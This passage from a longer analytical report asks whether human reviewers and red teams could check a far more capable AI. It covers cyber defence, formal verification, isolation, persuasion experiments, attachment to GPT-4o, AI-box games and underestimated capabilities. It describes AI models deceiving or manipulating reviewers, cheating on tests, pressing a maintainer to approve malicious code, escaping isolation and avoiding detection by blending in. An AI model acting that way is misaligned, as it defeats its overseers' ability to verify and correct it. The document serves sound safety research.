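*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) provides some of the best evidence for the defence. It describes tests in which AI systems defended simulated networks while others attacked them. Without an active defender, the attackers' success rates ranged from 41% to 100% across the types of simulated network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then defended two networks. In a military scenario with 15 machines, the attacker captured none of them. On a company network, Claude tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of captured machines by 45%.

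Claude Opus 4.6 was also the strongest attacker in these tests, so the gap between attacker and defender was much smaller than the one in this argument, and the tests don't show what happens when the defender is far behind. The researchers do conclude that models an organisation can run on its own computers can defend competently against the most advanced attackers, which is encouraging for a developer who can trust only weaker models.

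Defenders also benefit when attackers are careless. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the NCSC observed in March 2026 that attacks by then-current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reported that AI attackers still struggled with long operations and left warning signs. Both findings predate Astra. According to Diario TI, Haigh said in December that he still expected attacks by the newest models to be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time.

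Defenders have other advantages. They can read their own source code, rebuild a machine they distrust, cut the power, and plant decoys that only an intruder would touch. These measures should work well while the two sides are close in ability, but an AI with an extreme lead might recognise the decoys or act before anyone had a reason to cut the power. The developer could close the gap in skill by having a copy of the same AI defend the network. But the copy's aims would be just as uncertain, so people would need a way to check it.

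### Software with a proof

Formal verification, which the section on weaker checkers described for mathematics, is a stronger defence because a proof doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel, which is the central program that controls what every other program on a computer may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4's code does exactly what its specification requires. If the proof's assumptions hold, many common kinds of flaw that attackers exploit cannot occur in that code.

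The original kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof took around 20 person-years, including work on tools that others could reuse. At that rate, a proof for a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years. The kernel of Linux, a widely used operating system, has tens of millions of lines.

AI may change this calculation, because proofs about software are similar to the mathematical proofs that OpenAI's model has produced. Even an AI with uncertain aims could write them, since the program that checks them doesn't rely on the writer's honesty. Such proofs are one of the few defences that could improve as AI gets better, and they deserve more weight than they usually get in arguments that checking must fail.

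Formal verification still leaves attackers several ways in. The proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the hardware works as described. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that exploit the way processors speed up their work and can expose data that software was supposed to protect. A proof about a program's logic can't rule out a leak that its description of the hardware omits. A verified kernel can also run unverified programs, and an administrator can give the wrong person access to it. A wildly superhuman hacker would look for whatever the specification left out.

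### Isolated machines

The last resort is to put the AI on computers with no connection to anything else. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. A disconnected machine has far fewer openings than one behind a software barrier, and a developer can inspect the room to confirm that it has no cable or radio link.

Computers that are cut off from the internet are not completely isolated. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site whose control computers were not connected to the internet. People carry things in and out of isolated places because the machines there would otherwise be useless. Similarly, an isolated AI that writes software is valuable only if somebody eventually runs that software elsewhere, and then the isolation no longer protects anyone from the software.

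A developer can reduce this risk by limiting the AI's output. If the AI may only answer "yes" or "no", its answer cannot contain a malicious program. Twenty such answers can still form more than a million different sequences, but a person can read and investigate each answer before acting. Such an AI could help to choose between experiments people had already designed, but it could not write a company's software or run its network, which is the kind of work developers most want to sell. Somebody also still has to decide whether to believe the AI's answers, and isolating the computer does nothing to protect that decision.

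## Persuasion: what the experiments show and what a large lead would be

Persuasion acts on the judgement that reviewers use to verify an AI's work. A reviewer whom an AI has talked into a wrong conclusion may not notice, because being wrong feels much the same as being right. They also can't compare their opinion with a separate copy, as a developer can with a suspect log that is backed up on another machine.

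Suppose a monitoring system flags something an AI did, and the AI says the alarm is false and explains why. Staff can't ignore the explanation, because it may be true and the AI may be the only one who knows why it acted as it did. The developer can bring in a second reviewer who hasn't talked to the AI. This helps if the AI won over the first reviewer in conversation, but much less if the persuasive material is in the work itself, which the second reviewer also has to read.

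### Informing, persuading, manipulating and deceiving

Reviewers ought to change their minds when an AI gives them good evidence, so a developer can't protect them by blocking all influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) counts any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour as persuasion. Rational persuasion offers evidence and reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices, is a separate category.

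Informing is milder than any of these, because it means giving someone facts without pushing them toward a particular decision. Suppose an AI has written an update to a company's login system, and a reviewer has to approve it.

- The AI informs the reviewer if it lists every file that the update changes.
- It persuades rationally if it shows test results and argues that the update closes a known flaw.
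- It manipulates if it plays on the reviewer's fear of looking slow in front of colleagues.
- It deceives if it reports tests that it never ran.

An AI can mislead a reviewer with only true statements if it leaves out the one that matters. Deception also takes some skills that honest persuasion doesn't. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) names two: working out what the target cannot check, and keeping a false story consistent. An AI with a large lead over its reviewers could choose from many claims they cannot check. A developer also can't rely on asking reviewers whether the AI has manipulated them, because experts often define manipulation partly by the target's lack of full awareness, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

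Experiments by Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a monitor that looks for manipulative tactics would miss a lot. The studies included 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health, while a comparison group read one-sided cards instead. Some participants talked to a version that was told to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. Others talked to a version that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive anyone.

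In the policy conversations, an AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it did not. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did on three of the four measures, and they did not differ significantly from each other. The instructions did make the model more effective on some measures in finance and health, but counting manipulative tactics is still a poor way to measure how much an AI has influenced someone.

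### Four experiments with skilled persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could beat people who are good at persuading. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners, and registered their plans for each before collecting the data.

In the first three experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, about half the time OpenAI gives its staff to decide whether an alarm is false. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

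| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement, compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople, the best of 1,154 in a tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
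| AI, average of the first two experiments | Instructions to persuade with information | 13.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. They chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers estimated AI's lead over them at 4.6 points when they pooled AI's results across experiments, and at 6.0 points using the first experiment alone. The highest of their 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which was 4 points below AI's average.

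A shift of 13.9 points is large for a short chat, but it is far from control over what people think. Slightly more than half of the listeners who had opposed the position still didn't support it after talking to an AI. The other 48% did, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

The debaters received unusually extensive coaching. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

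The fourth experiment measured donations to the charity Save the Children. Participants talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, although people who have just been generous may rate the whole conversation more highly.

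These results are strong evidence about text conversations between strangers, but weaker evidence about the canvassers' usual work, where they can also use their voices and faces. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that AI might not outperform someone the listener already knows and trusts.

### Why the AI won

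An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To find out how much this difference in speed and length mattered, the researchers made the AI write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait a similar time before sending them.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared under the limits on speed and length. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The AI did 4.2 points worse than it had without the limits. Conversations stayed about as long as before, so it had not simply lost its listeners' attention.

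The limits mostly reduced how much information the AI gave. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with the limits, compared with about 37 without them. Listeners' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as far as their ratings of how well the AI had understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This figure is a correlation between group averages, and the researchers did not vary the number of claims by itself.

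The experiments also don't show why more claims should persuade more. Each claim may add a little, or listeners may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Or a listener may need to hear only one claim that suits them. If each claim had a 3% chance of suiting a given listener, 12 claims would persuade 31% of listeners and 37 claims would persuade 68%, although no single claim had become more convincing.

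A developer could apply this result by limiting how much an AI may write to its reviewers. Such a limit would be easy to impose and seems to remove a good deal of the AI's advantage. But even with the limit, the AI did as well as debaters who had spent weeks preparing, and reviewers of complicated work may need more than 50 words of explanation at a time.

### False claims and fading effects

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' claims with an automated system that searched the web. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones were. Listeners barely noticed the difference, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also associated with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot.

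The listeners had little reason to be careful, since a mistaken opinion about policy had no consequences for them. A professional reviewer can look things up, but at five minutes a claim, checking 37 claims would take about three hours, and the AI could produce 37 more in a few minutes. Spot checks could easily miss a single false claim on which the decision depends.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the listeners again. In the first three experiments, 2,782 listeners rated the same positions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

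Fading on this scale reduces the threat to elections, because a campaign needs opinions to last until polling day. It protects a developer much less, because a reviewer who approves a program at noon and has second thoughts in the evening has already let it run.

### A lead in degree or in kind

The AI in these experiments was superhuman, but the team test is whether a skilled team with months and good tools could have matched and understood what it did. A lead that disappears when the AI writes at human speed and length suggests that the AI was doing more of what good debaters already do.

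The human persuaders also worked under restrictions that a team would not have. Each wrote alone, and the researchers had disabled pasting to keep out AI-generated text, which also stopped people from sending prepared answers. With six months, a team could write thousands of passages on the ten issues, test them on volunteers and pick the most suitable one at each point in a conversation. Such a team might match or beat the AI, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test one.

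The AI won mostly by making ordinary factual claims that anyone can read and understand. Nobody can say exactly which claim changed which mind, but the same is true of a human politician's speech.

Researchers have already used the word "superpersuasive" on much weaker evidence. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier et al., 2025) describes an AI that competes in an American school debating format. Five debate coaches rated a few of its arguments above human-written ones, and it won 17 of 20 simulated rounds judged by another AI. Neither test measured whether a human audience changed its mind.

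The most convincing evidence of a lead in kind would be an AI that could reliably persuade informed, forewarned professionals to act against their duty. For example, a test might involve 40 reviewers who know their subject, know that an AI will try to mislead them, and could lose their jobs if they break a written rule never to approve a certain kind of program. If a team of the best human persuaders, with months to prepare, got two of them to break the rule and an AI got 35 to break it, the AI would have done something that people could not. If psychologists then studied the transcripts for months and still could not explain why the reviewers gave in, the result would also meet the other half of the team test.

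The AI would have to succeed reliably, because human swindlers also sometimes get professionals to break rules, and one success would prove little. The trial would also be hard to run. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically cause real harm to participants, and a reviewer who knows that nothing is at stake may give in out of curiosity. The lack of such evidence is therefore only weak reassurance, since it partly reflects how hard the evidence is to collect.

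### Why the ceiling may be low

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much harder to fool than is commonly thought. If listeners regularly lost out by believing what others told them, they would stop listening and speakers would gain nothing by talking, so communication can survive only if listeners filter what they hear. Mercier says they compare a claim with what they already believe and judge the speaker's competence and motives. When they can't evaluate a claim, they tend to keep their old view. He thinks propaganda and advertising have mostly failed, and that they succeeded where the audience was already inclined to agree.

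Hacking is recent, but people have always lived among others who gained by misleading them. If evolution has been strengthening listeners' defences all that time, the best human persuaders may already be close to the limit of what words can do, leaving an AI little room to surpass them.

Studies of political advertising fit this view. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. The average effects were small regardless of who sent the message, who saw it or when. If some combination of message and audience were highly persuasive, so many experiments should have shown signs of it.

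But Coppock's results don't show a limit on how persuasive a conversation can be, because a 30-second advertisement can't respond to a viewer's objections, and AI had a substantial effect in a 14-minute conversation. The tie between the limited AI and the debaters is better evidence of such a limit, since two very different persuaders were about equally persuasive, though it applies only to short text conversations between strangers.

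The evolutionary argument also has a gap, because any human defences against persuasion evolved against other people, who get tired, have reputations to lose and can talk to only a few listeners at a time. People judge speakers by who they are and what they stand to gain, and it isn't obvious how to judge an AI in these ways. Knowing that a message comes from an AI may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

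AI's lead over human persuaders seems to shrink a little when listeners know more about the issue. It was 7.0 points among those who knew relatively little and 5.4 among those who knew more. But these were members of the public, and those who knew more weren't necessarily experts with a duty to get the issue right.

### Long relationships and personal knowledge

A reviewer may work with the same AI every day for a year, and nobody has run a persuasion experiment that long. The closest evidence is about attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make it warmer and more personal for some people and colder and more formal for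 others.

At first, the warm versions were 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the difference had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who had talked to a warm version felt 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and the sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also relied on the AI slightly more, including by acting on its advice. Moderately warm versions were more effective than the warmest one, because people preferred them.

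So an AI can become less charming and harder to give up at the same time. Kirk and colleagues did not test whether attached users were easier to persuade, and it would be rash to assume they were, since people often argue with their friends. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a collection of repeated persuasive conversations and predicts that their effects will vary from person to person.

Knowledge of the individual has mattered less than one might expect, though the findings conflict. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises earlier work in which adapting arguments to a listener's demographic details or starting opinion had only a small effect on persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues cite another study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile worked significantly better. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the AI access to earlier conversations did not make it more appealing. None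 of these experiments gave an AI what it might learn about a colleague in a year of working together, such as which mistakes they are ashamed of and what time of day they stop reading carefully.

### Users' attachment to GPT-4o

Some ChatGPT users had become attached to GPT-4o by August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Users began to protest within hours, and the company brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, and about 13% described a practical dependence on it, for example in creative work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

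The posts came from only 381 accounts, all writing in English on one platform, and people often exaggerate in public. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses wider data. It estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 150,000 of every 100 million, show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. The company warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimate may change.

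The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that the chatbot caused the harm, because lonely or distressed people may use it more.

Users' feelings about GPT-4o helped to reverse its developer's decision to withdraw it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues from this case that emotional attachment shortens the time in which companies and regulators can effectively control an AI's behaviour. This can happen even if reviewers judge the system correctly, as long as many people would be upset to lose it.

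The episode is weaker as evidence of AI persuasion. GPT-4o had no known plan to win anyone over, and many users were customers who wanted the product they had paid for. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had asked for more time to move their work and preferred the old model's warmth. Users' attachment also didn't protect the model for long. OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people.

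### Many attempts

A persuader who fails with one reviewer can try another, or try the same one again next week. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, that somebody notices it and stops the AI with probability *c*, and that otherwise nothing changes. If the AI keeps trying, the probability that it succeeds before anyone stops it is

*p* / (*p* + *c*).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of discovery, the AI succeeds before being discovered about 9% of the time. If its attempts resemble normal work so closely that the chance of discovery falls to 0.1%, it succeeds about 91% of the time, although each attempt is no more convincing. So even if there is a low limit to what one conversation can achieve, a modestly persuasive AI that is hard to notice may be more dangerous than a highly persuasive one that everybody is watching.

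In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, an AI agent pressed a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

### The AI-box experiments

The best-known attempt to persuade a forewarned person to release an AI began in 2002, long before modern chatbots. Yudkowsky played an AI sealed inside a computer. Another person, the gatekeeper, had to talk to him by text for at least two hours and could win by refusing to let him out. The gatekeepers had said beforehand that nothing could persuade them, and they stood to gain some money if they held out. Yudkowsky reported that the first two let him out. He later played three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two.

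Three successes in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can study them. The gatekeepers were also volunteers interested in the question. Letting a human player out of a pretend box harmed nobody, so a gatekeeper may have done it to make an interesting point.

The game is more useful as a thought experiment. Many people first react to the danger of a persuasive AI by thinking they would just keep saying no. With the game in mind, they can imagine doing so for two hours against someone who has thought hard about how to change their answer. But a human played the AI, so if the results show anything about persuasion, it is that a reviewer might give in to an AI with no more than human skill.

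## How a red team can miss an ability

No published test has shown that an AI is wildly superhuman in hacking or persuasion. How much that should reassure a developer depends on whether its testers would have noticed such an ability. Suppose a red team has a model attack 100 practice targets and it breaks into 20. Another team, with better software around the same model and a bigger budget to run it, might get it into 60. A method nobody has thought of yet might get it into 90.

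Only the 20, the model's demonstrated ability, is a measurement. The 60 is its known potential, which is what it could do with the best methods anyone knows, and the 90 is its full potential. A red team can close the gap between demonstrated ability and known potential by working harder, and a second team can show the first how far it fell short. Nobody can directly measure the gap between known and full potential, and people see part of it only in hindsight, when someone invents a better method and finds that an old model was more capable than its scores suggested.

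Scores can also be too high, because a model may exploit a flaw in the test. AISI found that every model it checked for such cheating had attempted it. But the argument about a wildly superhuman AI concerns abilities that testers miss.

### Poor tools and small budgets

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a computer, it needs other software to run its commands, return the results and keep a record of what it has tried. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025), a paper from the AI safety group Palisade Research, collects cases in which one team published a low score for AI on a hacking test and another team then got a much higher one by improving this software.

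Later studies often report a model's time horizon instead of a percentage. This measure, from the AI-testing non-profit METR, is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses it to compare the same models with and without extra software on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the research firm Lyptus, with 291 hacking tasks and ten security professionals. Lyptus changed the token budget, which is the number of word fragments a model can read and write.

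| Test | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflows | Surrounding software | 5% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, advanced memory corruption | Surrounding software | 24% | 76% |
| InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o | Five weeks of elicitation work | 40% | 92% |
| Project Euler, GPT-5 | Surrounding software | 0.56 hours | 1.44 hours |
| Project Euler, Grok 4 Fast | Surrounding software | 0.32 hours | 1.73 hours |
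| Lyptus's tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex | Budget, from 2 to 10 million tokens | 3.1 hours | 10.5 hours |

The first three rows are past cases that testers have learned from. The last three are easier to interpret as calendar time. Lyptus estimates that time horizons in hacking have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. A budget five times as large raised the horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which is about 1.8 doublings, or roughly ten months of progress. In the Project Euler data, horizons doubled about every 75 days, so the extra software was equivalent to a little over three months of progress for GPT-5 and about six for Grok 4 Fast.

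Part of the Lyptus gain would be luck if the firm gave the larger budget only to tasks the model had already failed, since a second attempt sometimes works at any budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing two budgets on the same attempts. It calculates how many completed attempts by the model DeepSeek v4 Flash at a set of hacking challenges would have succeeded if each had been stopped at a cost of $0.80. The success rate was 76.1%, compared with 86.4% with the full $2.10. This gain is smaller than the one Lyptus found, but it is due entirely to the larger budget.

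Testers used to have good reason to keep token budgets small, because older models soon got stuck and gained little from extra tokens. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, that began to change in November 2025. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. The models AISI tested solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

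In these tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the model would need about 2.4 billion tokens to reach 60%. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost $10 on average, so a run that long might cost about $480, and a proper test needs many tasks and several runs of each. At some point the red team will stop paying, and its report will describe what the model can do with that budget. The success rate may well level off first, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest the pattern doesn't hold for all software tasks.

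A low fixed budget also hides more of the ability of newer models, which gain more from a large budget than older ones do. This makes progress look slower than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that raising the budget changes how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving.

Petrov and Volkov's own experience shows how easily competent testers can underestimate AI. In March 2025 they held a hacking competition for people and AI systems, and set the difficulty so that their own AI agent would solve about half of the 20 challenges. It solved 14, and four of the seven competing AI agents solved 19. One of the teams behind those four had spent about 500 hours on its software and another had spent 17, so effort alone doesn't explain the higher scores.

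A Palisade agent that had solved 19 of 20 challenges at the first event solved only 5 of 62 at a larger competition the same month, where another team's agent solved 20. Palisade's software couldn't interact with outside machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required, but this explains only part of the gap because about 20 challenges needed no such connection. Someone who had seen only Palisade's result might have concluded that AI was poor at these tasks.

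A model can score low because it refuses tasks, even if it has the skill to do them. In *Beyond Success Rate*, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in only 9.4% of attempts at the hacking challenges and refused the other 90.6%. It succeeded every time it tried, although the attempts it accepted may have been the easier ones. Testers can catch refusals by reading records of what the model did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test records that found both refusals and faulty tools. Refusals are easy to spot in these records, but a better approach that the model never tried would not appear in them.

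### Tests that run out

METR's method for estimating a time horizon also shows what happens when a test becomes too easy. Its testers record which of a set of tasks a model completes and how long each would take a skilled person. They then fit a curve to the results. In a simple version, the chance that the model completes a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *s* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. But if a model completes every task, nothing in the data limits *h*. A horizon of 20 hours fits well, 200 hours fits better, and 2,000 hours fits better still.

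METR's collection has 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the method. In practice, it can measure time horizons only up to about 16 hours, so it can't be used to tell how far past that limit an AI is. METR leaves models with longer horizons out of its trend line, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows the same rule in its projections. Sixteen hours is two working days, while the team test gives the human side months.

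Estimates become more uncertain even before they reach the limit. On the Project Euler problems, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 3.38 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.77 to 9.25 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the set included few very long problems that the model could fail.

AISI had the same difficulty with its shorter hacking tasks, only six of which should take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same with five, and with the sixth after AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. It therefore keeps the limit low so that it can compare models, though it knows the resulting time horizons are too short.

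Six tasks are also too few for strong conclusions. Even if they were a random sample of long hacking tasks, completing all six would support only the conclusion that the true success rate is about 61% or higher, by the same calculation as for the runs on Zero Energy. So a model with a perfect score could have a huge lead or a fairly modest one.

Public tests have become outdated just as fast. On Cybench, a widely used set of hacking challenges, the best scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. By July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* had reported a score of 94.1% for GPT-5.5 on a harder version. Some of the challenges that Sperisen and colleagues gave to people in 2025 were very difficult even for technical users with eight hours and the best chatbots available at the time. A year later, people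 with no security expertise could solve all of them with AI agents.

Organisations write harder tests, but these take time to build, and the builders have to guess how good the models will be when the tests are ready.

### Forecasts that came out too low

AISI has published enough of its estimates for outsiders to check them. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. The revision didn't depend on any one model, since the new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

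Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. In May, AISI couldn't say whether they marked a new trend or a one-off jump, and it warned that its curve was not a prediction. The curve described past results, and newer models soon exceeded it.

AISI also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, Engadget reports, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, did. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report, adds that AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year, but progress was still faster than it predicted.

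AISI's forecast was about the network it meant to build, and the router error made the real one easier. Without the error, the forecast might have held a little longer. But AISI's published errors about AI ability have all been underestimates, even though its staff know the subject as well as anyone.

A red team that underestimates how fast AI will improve will build tests that are too easy. In the five months that AISI spent building Zero Energy, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown by 54% if it doubled every 8 months, and would have more than doubled at the faster rate. If a team designs a test to be slightly too hard for the current best model, the test will be easy for the newest model by the time it is finished, and the team will again learn only that the model's ability exceeds what the test can measure. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest'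 British cybersecurity test*, AISI sees no evidence so far that progress in hacking will slow down.

### Scoring without an answer key

In most hacking tests, the designers put a flaw into the target and know how to exploit it. This lets them judge how hard the task is, but it also limits the test to tricks they already understand. If the flaw is public, the model may remember it rather than discover it. Looking for unknown flaws in real products avoids both problems, but once the maker fixes a flaw that one model found, nobody can give the next model the same task.

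Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes challenges that give every model the same task but don't suggest a route. Each challenge uses a real system, such as a phone or a database, with its normal defences and no planted flaw. Irregular fixes the goal, the starting position, the tools and the budget. It also hides a piece of text that a model can obtain only by reaching the goal, so anyone can confirm a success without knowing how the model achieved it.

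Difficulty is harder to establish, because nobody knows the easiest route or whether any route exists. Irregular first predicts the difficulty from how readable the code is, how closely experts have examined it, how often people have found flaws in it, how strong its defences are, and how many steps an attack would probably need. It then places the challenge in one of four bands, from Easy to Elite. After the models have run, Irregular checks the prediction against the routes they found.

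It also gives credit for partial progress. For example, a phone's web browser shouldn't be able to tell which other apps are on the phone. Irregular installs an app with a name found nowhere else. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has obtained information it shouldn't have, even if it never reaches the goal. Automatic checks detect such signs where they can, and experts judge the rest with help from an AI that Irregular calibrates against the experts' grades.

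Any one prediction may be wrong, so Irregular judges a model's ability by the pattern of results across the whole set of challenges. It compares models only on the same version of the set and at the same time, because a challenge may become much easier within three months if somebody publishes a relevant flaw.

This is probably about as well as anyone can do without an answer key. Irregular described the result of an earlier difficulty-rating system as a framework for making a judgement and "not an objective score". The method is weakest when a model fails a challenge, because the experts can't tell whether there was no route or the model missed one. The second check on difficulty also needs successes, and even Astra had none in the Elite band. Irregular therefore has little beyond its predictions for that band, which a wildly superhuman AI would be the first to clear.

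Experts can only give credit for partial progress they recognise. An expert who reads the record of a failed attempt will notice a half-finished version of a familiar attack, but may mistake a half-finished unfamiliar attack for aimless wandering and mark it as an ordinary failure.

### Strategies nobody has thought of

Suppose that in 1800 a shipping company offers a prize for the fastest way to get news across an ocean. A contestant with a telegraph cable would score nothing if the judges timed ships between two lighthouses, but would win if they recorded when the news arrived, even though no judge had imagined a telegraph.

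A red team's lack of imagination therefore matters less when the team tests for a result and leaves the method open. Zero Energy worked this way and so exposed a router error that its own builders had missed. A red team that tried only known attacks could have missed it too.

But someone has to choose which result to measure, and that also takes imagination, because a team can't test for a harm that nobody has thought of. A red team might ask whether an AI can talk reviewers into approving a bad program, and count approvals. If the AI instead changed the standard by which they judge all later programs, the count would look normal. A team can also measure only what it can grade. It can see whether a listener donates money, but not whether a brilliant new argument about safety is sound.

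More money, better software or a second team can make up for a small budget or poor tools. Adding more of these doesn't help when nobody thinks to look for an ability, and even ten red teams from similar backgrounds will share many of the same ideas about what to look for.

### What a run of failures proves

Even where the red team tests for the right thing, a clean record proves less than people tend to think. Suppose that a model's attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%:

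*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 10 failures this gives 26%, and for 100 it gives 3%. A quick approximation for large *n* is 3/*n*.

A developer will usually run an AI far more often in real use than in testing, so small probabilities add up. The last column of this table shows the chance of at least one success in 1,000 real attempts if *p* equals its upper bound.

| Failed test runs | Upper bound on *p* | Chance of a success in 1,000 real attempts |
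|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But a developer relying on tests alone needs many more test runs than real attempts to show that the rate is low enough. Showing that 10,000 real attempts have less than a 1% chance of even one success would take about 3 million test runs, all of them failures. At AISI's average of $10 a run, that would cost about $30 million for one kind of attack on one target.

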